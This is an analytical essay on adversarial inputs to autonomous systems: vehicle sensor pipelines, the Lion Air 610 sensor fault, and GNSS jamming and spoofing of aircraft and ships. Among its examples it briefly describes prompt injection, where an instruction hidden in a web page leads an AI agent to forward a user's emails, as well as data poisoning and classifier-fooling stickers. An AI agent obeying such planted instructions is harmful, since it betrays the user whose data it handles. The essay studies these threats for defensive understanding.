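# Adversarial inputs to autonomous systems as a form of incorrect data

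## How data errors become wrong actions

An adversarial input is data that someone has deliberately created or altered, at the source, at the sensor or in transit, to make a system that uses it go wrong. Autonomous systems act on incoming data without a person approving each step. They include self-driving cars, drones, aircraft autopilots, power-grid control software, and AI agents that read web pages and then send emails. Anyone who can manipulate the data such a system receives has some influence over what it does, often without touching its software. For example, a false satellite-navigation signal can put a ship's computed position miles away from the ship, and a sentence hidden in a web page can redirect an AI agent.

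Accidental faults, such as a broken sensor, bad weather, interference or a calibration mistake, are an older and more familiar source of incorrect data than adversarial inputs. A computer processes a wrong value the same way whatever its origin, so both kinds of error lead to wrong actions by the same route. That route is easier to study in accidents, because investigators have traced some of them from start to finish.

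### From sensor to action

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones mostly share one design. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) described it in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect the machine's surroundings. A satellite-navigation receiver supplies its position, and an inertial measurement unit senses its acceleration and rotation. Perception software turns the camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects, such as a lorry 40 metres ahead in the same lane, while localization software works out where the machine is. Prediction software estimates how nearby objects will move over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, braking or rotor speed.

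How a data error becomes a wrong action depends on the machine. A car has to know which lane it is in, so it relies heavily on a detailed map and on combining several sensors. A drone needs inertial data to stay upright. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, the innermost control loop runs about 400 times a second, so a wrong inertial reading can reach the motors within milliseconds, whereas a phantom car on a road has to get through perception, tracking and prediction before the real car brakes.

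Each stage passes on a conclusion and drops most of the evidence behind it. The planner receives a detected lorry without the pixels, so a false detection arrives in the same format as a real one. Later stages can also change an error. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, object tracking can bridge the gaps in an error that appears in only some camera frames, and prediction can turn a misplaced object at medium range into an apparent collision close by. Other stages filter errors out. They argued that a disturbance at the sensor matters only if it survives the later modules and changes the vehicle's physical behaviour. These rules are based on expert judgement and a reading of the literature, not on measured rates.

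Not every autonomous system has all these stages. Grid control software estimates voltages and power flows from many meter readings, and operators or automatic controls act on the estimate. An AI agent reads text and writes more text, some of which other software executes as commands. Some newer cars use a single neural network from camera to steering, a design that Zhang and colleagues left out of their survey. Such a network may not produce an intermediate list of objects that an engineer could inspect.

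### Sensor fusion and the residual

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the system's position or surroundings. It is useful because sensors have different weaknesses. For example, combining satellite positioning with inertial measurements works better than using either alone. Satellite positions stay accurate over hours, but they jump about and are unavailable in tunnels. Inertial measurements are smooth from moment to moment, but their small errors add up until the computed position is far from the true one.

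A common tool for this is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeats two steps. It predicts the next measurement from its current estimate and a model of how the system moves. Then it corrects the estimate using the residual, which is the difference between the actual measurement and the prediction.

If a car passes the 100-metre mark at 20 metres per second, the filter predicts that it will be at 120 metres one second later. The satellite receiver measures 123 metres, so the residual is 3 metres. How far the estimate should move depends on how uncertain each figure is. If the prediction is typically off by 1 metre and the receiver by 2, the squared uncertainties are 1 and 4, and the filter gives the measurement one fifth of the weight. The new estimate is 120 plus one fifth of 3, or 120.6 metres, and the loop repeats from that estimate.

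The residual also helps detect faults. With those uncertainties, residuals of 2 or 3 metres are routine, but one of 60 metres almost certainly means that something has broken. Many systems discard such a reading, or stop using the sensor if the large residuals continue. But the filter has no access to the car's true position. It can only test whether a measurement fits the model and the other sensors, so it will accept a wrong measurement that fits them.

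### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "fault", "error" and "failure", which are almost interchangeable in ordinary speech. The distinction helps locate where something went wrong in the chain from fault to failure. A failure is an event in which what the system delivers departs from what it should deliver. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

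Many errors never become failures. Fresh data may overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it, or a second channel may outvote it. When an error does get out of a component, the sequence starts again one level up, because one component's failure is an external fault for any component that relies on it. For example, if a sensor fails by reporting a wrong angle, that failure is an external fault for the flight computer.

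The four authors wrote that an external fault can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the external one take effect, though later in the paper they soften this to "usually". They noted that radiation upsetting an unshielded circuit closely resembles an intruder exploiting a software flaw, and they call a malicious external fault an attack. Designers can rarely eliminate external faults such as solar flares or careless repairs, but they can often remove the vulnerabilities that let those faults take effect.

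### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737-8 (MAX), took off from Jakarta and crashed into the sea within twelve minutes, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account by Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces how a single wrong value introduced during a sensor repair led to wrong movements of the stabilizer on the aircraft's tail.

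The value was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When it grows too large, the wing stalls. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, each with a small vane that turns with the airflow. Mechanics had installed the left sensor in Denpasar the day before the crash. A repair shop in Florida had replaced that sensor's worn vane in 2017 and, KNKT concluded, most likely calibrated the sensor wrongly, so that it read 21 degrees too high. A switch in the wrong position on the shop's test instrument could have introduced the bias and hidden it from the final check. A test after installation should have exposed the bias, but the engineer did not record the readings, and KNKT could not establish that the test had succeeded.

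The sensor that the mechanics removed had failed in a more manageable way. Its signal went out of range, the computers detected this, and the captain's display marked speed and altitude as invalid. The replacement sent a normal-looking signal with a wrong value.

The left air data computer uses the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so the wrong angle made the two pilots' instruments show different readings. Seconds after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173, and soon afterwards they showed 340 feet and 570 feet. The stall warning began to shake the captain's control column as the nose wheel left the runway. Once the flaps were up, the wrong angle also triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack.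 In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS responded to a high angle by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The right-hand sensor gave usable readings throughout, and the flight recorder logged both sensors, but MCAS read only one. It ran in one of two flight control computers, each of which took the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side, and the left computer was in control on the first flight of the day. The miscalibration was a fault outside the flight control software, but the software was vulnerable to it because it relied on one sensor.

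MCAS had a second weakness. When a pilot countered the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS reset, waited five seconds and, because the measured angle was still high, pushed the nose down again. It did this more than twenty times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up and held the aircraft roughly level. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel each new push. Within a minute the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The pull on the control column passed 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

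Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor the evening before, and MCAS activated repeatedly on that flight too. After twelve activations, and 3 minutes and 40 seconds, those pilots cut power to the stabilizer motor, trimmed by hand and landed in Jakarta. The fault and the error were the same on both flights, but the first crew stopped the error before it became a catastrophe. The captain's log entry mentioned only the symptoms on his displays, chiefly the disagreement in speed and altitude. This made the wrong angle look like a pressure problem, so the engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines.

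Boeing intended an alert to appear when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, which they did. The alert would have pointed to the sensors, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. The crash had other causes besides the sensor and the software. KNKT identified nine contributing factors, and ANTARA's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* reports that the KNKT chairman said avoiding any one of them might have prevented the accident.

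### Hazard analysis and threat model

A hazard analysis is a study of how unintended faults and conditions could lead to harm, and how often. Engineers typically rate the severity of each hazard and then require the design to keep the hazard's probability below a limit, which is lower for more severe hazards.

Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognize the movement and promptly trim it out. Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to use more rigorous methods, such as a fault tree, which works backwards from a bad outcome to the combinations of faults that could produce it. The simulator tests behind the rating did not include a wrong angle-of-attack input, repeated activations or the full stabilizer movement that the final design allowed. According to KNKT,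 a "major" hazard may have a probability of up to one in 100,000. The next class up, "hazardous", requires sensors with less than a one-in-10-million chance of failing, which generally means taking measurements from two sensors.

KNKT put the actual rate on the MAX at about one failure per million hours, which is acceptable for the first class but too high for the second. That figure is based on a single failure in a fleet with roughly half a million flight hours. KNKT also cites the longer record of the 737, which has 25 false or genuine stall-warning activations around take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per ten million hours. Most of these came from sensor failures. The two estimates differ tenfold, but both are based on counted events, so more flight hours would narrow the gap.

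Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* explains that the redesigned flight control system compares the two sensors when the flaps are up, and that a difference of 5.5 degrees or more keeps MCAS from acting. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one, so switching the function off is a sensible response. This check would have stopped the chain of events on flight 610. It assumes that the two vanes will not go wrong in the same way at the same time. Avižienis and colleagues wrote that redundancy in general relies on the independence of the duplicate channels; faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors, which a comparison cannot detect.

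A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and can access, and what would happen if they succeeded. It usually includes a rating of how hard the attack would be, in place of the failure rate used in a hazard analysis.

The 21-degree error on flight 610 was not deliberate. An attacker would have no reason to choose a value that the other instruments would show to be absurd, or to leave the second sensor reading correctly if both were within reach. The number of past sensor failures also doesn't give the probability of an attack. The remaining questions are which checks still work when someone has chosen the wrong value, and what can replace the failure rate.

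## What makes incorrect data adversarial

A hostile technician could have given the angle-of-attack sensor on flight 610 the same 21-degree error on purpose, and MCAS would have pushed the nose down in the same way. If a system responds to an error the same way whatever its cause, deliberate errors may not need their own category. Researchers who classify data problems disagree about whether they do.

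### Deception as one data problem among several

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that a military autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to build and test it. Such data are hard to get on a battlefield, so these systems are certain to fail at some point, but nobody can predict how. The report calls these failures "known unknowns".

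*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of UNIDIR's research, lists the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment data. These classes don't specify who or what caused the problem. Deception is not a separate class, and it can cause any of the four. For example, smoke leaves a camera with incomplete data whether it comes from a burning building or a soldier's smoke grenade. *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, Law in Action's excerpt from a 2021 *Economist* article, mentions a weapon trained on Russian uniforms, which would be less reliable against Chinese ones. That mismatch is accidental, but soldiers who know about it could exploit it by changing what they wear.

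Grouping adversarial inputs with other incorrect data makes sense for the people affected by the resulting errors. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel imagined a reconnaissance drone that, "as a result of spoofing or bad data", wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who act on that rating wouldn't necessarily know it was faulty and might have no time to check it. Knowing whether an enemy or a dirty lens had caused the mistake would not help them. Engineers can also test how a system handles missing or wrong data without first deciding what might cause the problem.

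Grouping adversarial inputs with other incorrect data hides that an opponent may have foreseen the failure. In a UNIDIR press release (2021), Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", which is reasonable from the operator's side. But an opponent who has captured a similar system can try inputs on it until one works, and then knows in advance how the operator's system will fail.

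The term "incorrect data" also leaves out motive. The *Economist* excerpt notes that pedestrians have no reason to fool self-driving cars, while soldiers work hard to avoid being seen. The remark about pedestrians is too sweeping, since civilians sometimes have ordinary reasons to interfere with sensors, such as hiding from an employer. Still, deception is more common on a battlefield than in a city, even though dust may be equally common in both. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) wrote that until recently scarcely anyone seriously considered that someone might deliberately exploit weaknesses in autonomous weapons, although the ethical and legal debate about such weapons had gone on for more than a decade.

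Two years after *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR published a classification that separates the two causes. In *AI and International Security*, Puscas (2023) put unintended failures that stem from the limits of the technology under "safety risks" and intentional attacks under "cybersecurity risks". This restores motive as a criterion, but it splits some weaknesses between the two categories. Brittleness, the tendency of an AI system to fail when conditions change, is a safety risk, while an attack that exploits it is a cybersecurity risk. Puscas acknowledged that the boundaries between categories are not always clear-cut.

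### Objective, intent and capability

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, which defines fault, error and failure, sorts faults by eight criteria. Three of these criteria (objective, intent and capability) apply only to faults that humans cause.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" classifies human-made faults by objective, intent, and capability. A fault is malicious if someone introduced it to harm the system. Nonmalicious faults are nondeliberate if they result from mistakes, which are unintended actions, and deliberate if they result from bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. Designers make bad decisions when they trade safety margins for performance or cost, and operators make them when they break a procedure without realizing what damage could follow. Nonmalicious faults are also divided by capability into accidents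 and incompetence, and a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which occurred.

In this taxonomy, a "deliberate" fault results from an intended action, whether or not anyone meant harm. On flight 610, a wrong switch position during calibration would be a nondeliberate fault, while the choice to let MCAS read a single sensor would be a deliberate fault but not an attack. The taxonomy does not classify malicious faults by intent or capability, because their objective makes those distinctions unnecessary.

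"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" counts both harmful software, such as viruses, and intrusion attempts as malicious faults. An intrusion attempt can be physical, such as heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let software get around its security. False sensor signals fit easily in the same category. A person who sticks tape on a road sign is harder to classify, because the paper describes an intruder as someone who tries to exceed whatever authority they have, and the person with the tape doesn't need any access to the car.

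Most successful attacks have an innocent cause as well as a hostile one, because the vulnerability an attacker exploits is typically an ordinary software flaw, which is classed as nonmalicious and nondeliberate.

### Origin, layer and effect

*Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) surveys research on software-controlled machines, including drones, cars, industrial plants and medical devices. It classifies every disturbance by origin, layer and effect. The origin is unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic". The layer is the part of the system where the disturbance first becomes visible or can first take effect: the physical process, the sensors, the estimator, the controller, the firmware or the network. The effect is a corrupted value, disturbed timing or a mismatch between the software's model and the real machine.

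This scheme classifies a forged satellite-navigation signal as adversarial data that corrupts a value at the sensor layer. False commands that an attacker injects into a car's internal network are also adversarial and corrupt values, but at the network layer. An attack that delays messages on the same network disturbs timing instead. Because the scheme labels cause and symptom separately, it can distinguish a broken receiver from a deceived one even when the layer and effect are the same, which UNIDIR's four data problems do not allow.

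The control-semantic origin is the weak point because it overlaps with the other two. It covers cases in which the software's model of the machine no longer matches the machine, as when a drone takes on a payload that changes its inertia but its controller keeps the old settings. Bulusu also gives miscalibration as an example, so the sensor on flight 610 would belong here and not among the unintentional faults, even though nobody intended the error. Someone could also overload a drone on purpose. The overlap arises because "control-semantic" describes what went wrong, while the other two origins describe whether anyone intended it. The 2004 question about objective avoids this problem.

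The layer label records only where a disturbance appears, which may not be where the attacker acted. Knowing what the attacker changed is more useful for judging whether the data are incorrect.

### When the data are accurate

An attacker can cause a system to make errors by altering physical objects, even if its sensors record those objects accurately. In an experiment that Popular Science described, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In another, an object-recognition program classified an apple as an iPod because a paper label on it read "iPod". Both cameras accurately recorded the altered objects, and the errors occurred when software interpreted the images.

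Whether the data were incorrect depends on the stage of processing. The car's perception software received an accurate image but produced a false speed limit, which the planning software then received as data. In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, the tape is an external fault and the misread number is the first error. Decoys work similarly, but a good decoy would also mislead a person, whereas most drivers would still read the taped sign as 35.

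An attacker can also falsify the measurement itself. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing the signals. If a transmitter on the ground sends the signals instead, the receiver may time them perfectly, but the results are not distances to satellites. Bulusu describes a more direct attack, in which sound makes the tiny mechanical parts of a drone's gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope then registers a rotation that isn't happening, and the error passes through the estimator to the controller and can destabilize the drone.

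Finally, an attacker with access to a network can interfere after the data has been measured correctly, either by rewriting a reading on its way to the controller or by recording readings and replaying them later. Bulusu mentions replay attacks on Modbus, a communication protocol common in industrial plants, which imitate legitimate sensor updates. A replayed reading is a special case because it was correct when it was recorded. If an attacker presents a tank's noon level reading at three o'clock, only the implied time is false.

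Some adversarial inputs are instructions, which are neither true nor false. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page for an AI agent to forward a user's emails, and the agent may retrieve it exactly as it appears on the page.

The premise that adversarial inputs are incorrect data therefore holds for forged signals and altered readings. It holds for replayed data only if the time counts as part of the data, and it fails for stickers and hidden instructions. In each case, someone chose the input so that the system would reach a wrong conclusion or take a wrong action. The narrower machine-learning term "adversarial example" rests on the same idea. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, describe such examples as specially crafted to cause mispredictions. This definition depends on the examples'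 purpose and does not require them to be false.

An adversarial input reaches a system that is already in use. Tampering with training data, usually called data poisoning, happens earlier. The U.S. Naval Institute describes how adversaries could corrupt this data so that the military fields an unreliable system. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists data poisoning and sensor spoofing as separate attacks.

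### One category or two

The argument for treating accidental and adversarial errors as one category is that the system processes both in the same way and usually cannot check what caused them. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) makes this point about machines that learn in combat. Some experiences will mislead these machines by chance, for instance when an unsuitable action happens to succeed, and an enemy may deliberately cause others. In either case, the machine has to distinguish instructive experiences from misleading ones. The paper proposes checking what the machine has learned against other models and other kinds of data, which could help with both kinds of error.

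Dependability and security researchers were converging on the same subject. Avižienis and colleagues wrote that dependability researchers had found that nonmalicious faults were only part of their problem, while security researchers, who had concentrated on keeping information secret, had found that they also needed to keep systems correct and available.

The argument against treating ordinary errors and adversarial inputs as a single category is that the defences against them rest on different assumptions. According to Bulusu, control engineers typically assume that noise stays within known limits, whereas security researchers assume that an opponent acts strategically and may violate any assumption about what the system can trust. A filter that handles ordinary noise well can fail if an attacker shapes a disturbance to resemble that noise. The remedies also differ, because replacing a miscalibrated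 sensor fixes the problem but doesn't stop an attacker who deceived the old sensor from deceiving the new one.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different jobs. An engineer can ignore the cause of a wrong speed reading when working out what it would do to a car or which vulnerability to remove, but has to consider the cause when estimating how often wrong readings will occur or whether a particular check will catch them.

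### Hard cases for intent

If the cause of an error matters for some purposes, there must be a way to decide which errors count as deliberate. The obvious test is whether somebody intended the error, but this is hard to apply when an act aimed at one system affects another.

A driver who wanted to hide his movements from his employer carried a jammer that drowned out the satellite signals his vehicle's tracker needed. The jammer also disturbed satellite-navigation equipment at Newark airport in New Jersey. The driver had a hostile objective towards the tracker, but his reason for carrying the jammer doesn't indicate one towards the airport. His interference with the airport's equipment resembles what Avižienis and colleagues call a deliberate, nonmalicious interaction fault, in which someone breaks a rule without realizing what damage could follow, although their examples involve a system's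 own operators. The same transmission was therefore a malicious fault for the tracker and a nonmalicious one for the airport's equipment, because the label depends on how the act relates to a particular system, not on the signal alone.

For the airport, the jammer was much like accidental interference. The driver hadn't chosen the signal for its effect on the airport, and its timing depended on where he drove. If the airport had improved its equipment, he would have had no reason to respond. Engineers could estimate the risk from many such drivers by counting past disturbances, as they do with component failures.

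Spoofing aimed at drones is harder to classify. Suppose a military unit transmits false satellite signals to divert enemy drones, and a nearby airliner computes a false position from them. The airliner's error is an accident by the test of intent, since nobody wanted it, but someone designed the signals to pass as genuine. A successful spoof gives a receiver a plausible position, whereas jamming leaves it with nothing usable, which it can often detect. The airliner therefore needs the same checks as it would against an attacker targeting it. Past counts are also less reliable here than at Newark, because the unit may change its signals once the drones can reject them, and the airliner will receive the new signals too.

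Sometimes incorrect data has no adversary behind it. In an analysis for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) wrote that possible false detections account for by far the largest category of self-driving-car crashes. The car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist, and the vehicle behind hits it. Half of all autonomous-vehicle crashes involve the car being struck from behind, compared with about 30% for human drivers. The cause of the false detections is unknown, although some evidence points to shadows, and a low sun that washes out the sensor could also contribute.

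A shadow could, by chance, have the same effect on a classifier as a pattern that an attacker had optimized. If the two produced identical pixels, no analysis of the image could tell them apart. The shadow would be an accidental data fault and the optimized pattern an adversarial input, purely because of how each came about. An accidental pattern can also become adversarial without changing. If someone notices that a certain shadow makes cars brake and paints a copy of it on a road to make them brake, the copy is an attack.

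Incorrect data should be called adversarial only if someone wanted a system to go wrong. But intent is a poor guide to which checks will work, so engineers choosing checks need to know how the error behaves.

### How chosen errors behave

The most important difference is that an attacker looks for the inputs that do the most damage, while accidents expose a system to whatever its surroundings happen to contain. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, a "small but carefully chosen manipulation", such as a piece of tape on a stop sign, is enough to take control of an AI system.

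An attacker can make a rare failure likely by selecting the input that causes it. Suppose that one pattern in a million makes a car's classifier fail, so that a car meeting patterns at random fails about once in a million encounters. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can try patterns in advance and show the car only one that worked. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, a million tries give a 63% chance and five million give more than 99%. The measured failure rate of one in a million is still correct for random patterns, but it doesn't predict how often the car will fail when an attacker chooses the patterns.

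An attacker can also wait to cause an error until it will matter and stop before anyone investigates, whereas an ordinary sensor fault may appear at a harmless moment or during a ground test. Bulusu notes that adversarial faults are often precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary disturbances by statistics alone. An inspection that finds nothing wrong with the sensor is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the concern is an attack than when it is a broken part.

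Persistence distinguishes attacks from faults less well. An attacker can sustain an error for as long as they have access, but a miscalibrated sensor can also cause a lasting error. The sensor on the aircraft used for flight 610 gave wrong readings on two consecutive flights. Persistence is more informative when an error returns after a repair that should have removed it, although a bad repair can have the same result.

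Adaptation is the clearest sign of an opponent. When a manufacturer installs a better filter, an attacker may study it and look for a way past it, whereas the weather doesn't change in response. However, adaptation can only be observed over repeated encounters, and some attacks never show it, such as a sticker that stays the same after its maker leaves.

Selection and adaptation rarely show in a single reading, and *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* calls adversarial inputs exceedingly difficult to detect in isolation. The size of an error, the falsity of a value and the amount of harm don't reliably distinguish an attack from an accident either. A broken part can produce a large error, while a careful attacker may introduce only a small one or use accurate data. In both cases, the harm depends on what the system does next.

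An error may seem to respond to an operator's corrections even when no adversary is involved. On flight 610, a fixed sensor error and the way MCAS reset itself were enough to make the stabilizer repeatedly undo the captain's corrections, though someone who saw only that pattern might suspect an intruder.

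## False signals sent to sensors

Most sensors calculate the quantity they report from a simpler measurement. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals, and a gyroscope calculates rotation from the movement of a tiny vibrating part. Each calculation depends on an assumption about what caused the measured effect, for example that a radio signal came straight from a satellite. An attacker who causes the same effect in another way makes a properly working sensor give a wrong result.

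*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum et al., 2025) calls an attack "in-band" if it uses the type of signal the sensor is built to receive, such as a false satellite signal, and "out-of-band" if it uses something else, such as sound aimed at a gyroscope. Both can be a form of spoofing.

### Satellite navigation

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. Light covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small timing errors matter, and the receiver's own clock is never accurate enough. If that clock is wrong by *b* seconds, every distance is wrong by the same amount:

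measured distance = true distance + *c* × *b*

Here *c* is the speed of light. The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and *b*, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

The calculation works only if each signal travelled directly from the satellite identified in it. The operators of these systems publish the format of their open civil signals so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, and an attacker can use the same documents to imitate the signals. Older civil signals contain nothing that proves who sent them, although some newer ones include such proof. Genuine signals are also very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them.

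Spoofing often puts many receivers in the same wrong place, and the reason follows from the equation. Suppose one transmitter imitates a set of satellites. Its signals take longer to reach a distant ship than a near one, but the extra delay is the same for every imitated satellite, so the calculation treats it as clock error. Both ships compute the same false position, which depends only on the timing differences between the imitated signals.

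A sudden change of position is easy to notice, because no ship can move 80 kilometres in a second. In a gradual takeover, the false signals match the real ones at first, so the computed position doesn't change. Once the receiver is following the false signals, the attacker slowly moves the position away. If the position drifts sideways by half a metre per second, each step is smaller than the normal scatter in a receiver's positions, and the drift looks like the effect of a current. After half an hour the error is 900 metres, but a check that compares each position with the previous one has never found a difference of more than half a metre.

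A false position then leads the ship off course. If the false position drifts to the left of the planned route, the autopilot or helmsman steers right until the display shows the ship back on the route, which puts the real ship to the right of it. Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this in 2013 on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission and with their equipment on board. The navigation equipment raised no alarm, and the crew steered the yacht off course while correcting a drift that had not happened.

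Multipath reflection is the accidental fault most like spoofing. A satellite's signal bounces off a building or cliff before it reaches the receiver, and the longer path makes the satellite seem farther away. The receiver can then compute a believable position on the wrong street. But the error depends on the surroundings of each antenna and changes as the antenna moves, so reflections would not give several separate ships the same false position, as a single spoofing transmitter can. Comparing ships' positions can therefore help distinguish spoofing from reflection, but not when an attacker moves only one ship's position by a small amount.

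### Interference with aircraft

Aircraft continually broadcast their position and a rating of how precise it is, so interference with their receivers leaves a public record. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) looks for places where several aircraft report poor precision after reporting good precision earlier in the same flight. A broken receiver would affect only one aircraft, so this pattern suggests jamming. To find spoofing, EASA looks for successive positions too far apart for any aircraft to have flown between them in the time available. This test would miss a gradual takeover, because the false positions stay close together. One of EASA's 30-day tables from 2026 lists 49 affected regions of airspace, ten of them marked for spoofing.

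The longest series of figures comes from the airlines' trade association. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts losses of GPS signal in data that aircraft record automatically:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

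The rate doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then almost levelled off. 256 Business News' *EASA and IATA roll out coordinated action plan to counter rising threat* gives a 220% increase over the same period, also from IATA's data, but that figure is for the number of events, which also rises when the data cover more flights. Neither figure is a good measure of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can go on reporting a position. IATA considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming, because crews notice jamming almost at once, but it was still developing a measure of spoofing in February 2026.

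A false position can affect systems other than navigation. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares its position with a stored map of the ground, so spoofing can set off a "pull up" warning where there is no danger or suppress a real one. EASA asks airlines to report steep climbs that pilots make in response to false warnings without first coordinating with air traffic control. The effects can also outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. According to Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, ICAO (the UN's aviation body) has reported aircraft entering North Atlantic airspace with systems that had not recovered from earlier spoofing, which adds to crews' and controllers' workload.

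Some of the most detailed regional figures come from the Baltic. Sweden and five neighbouring states told ICAO that interference had affected 122,607 flights by 365 airlines between January and April 2025, according to Defence Matters. In April it affected an average of 27.4% of flights. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) reports that the states traced the interference to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. The count combines jamming and spoofing, and an affected flight was not necessarily in danger. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency says flights remain safe because aircraft use several navigation systems at once. BB.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026) describes a tentative improvement by May 2026, though incidents were still well above what was considered normal before 2022.

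ICAO's governing council said the interference came from Russian territory in *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation*, a paper for the organization's 2025 assembly. According to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025), the assembly rebuked Russia, which denies jamming navigation signals in the region. Signal measurements can locate a transmitter, but they can't show whether its operator wanted to disrupt airliners or accepted the disruption while trying to stop drones. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Humphreys said that much Russian jamming and spoofing was directly tied to the war in Ukraine, but that interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, was more likely to be offensive.

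### Interference with ships

Ships broadcast their satellite-derived positions through the automatic identification system (AIS), which other ships and tracking companies receive. If spoofed satellite signals give a ship's receiver a false position, the crew unknowingly broadcasts it. Someone can also transmit false AIS messages without affecting any ship's navigation, so a tracking map that shows a ship on land doesn't prove that its crew had the wrong position.

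The heaviest recent interference has been in and around the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company Windward counted an average of 970 ships a day affected by jamming or spoofing there in mid-June 2025, according to Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz*. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reported about 1,100 affected ships during the 2026 conflict, with false positions that put some at airports and one group over a nuclear power plant. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security advisories to merchant ships, recorded more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. These figures count ships per day, total ships and separate events, so they can't be used to tell whether interference was worse in 2026 than in 2025.

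JMIC (2026) called the interference "sporadic and localised" in April, and in early May reported less of it than in March. Days later, about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots but making no progress. The shared false position points to spoofing, although Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) called it jamming. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reported an earlier, more plausible pattern, in which ships seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait although they were not following those tracks.

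According to Lloyd's List, both sides in the 2026 conflict used jamming and spoofing either to protect themselves from drones and other unmanned threats or to support their own attacks. Merchant ships were often not the intended targets. Public counts of affected vehicles largely omit drones because they rely on broadcast positions, which airliners and merchant ships transmit but military drones generally do not. The counts therefore cannot show how often spoofing diverts a drone.

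### Two ships near reefs

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, west of Jeddah in the Red Sea. There is good evidence of interference in the area. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which relays warnings to merchant ships, said several ships had reported GPS disruption lasting hours, according to gCaptain. The Antonia's AIS positions jumped around, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes that they placed the ship about 80 kilometres inland.

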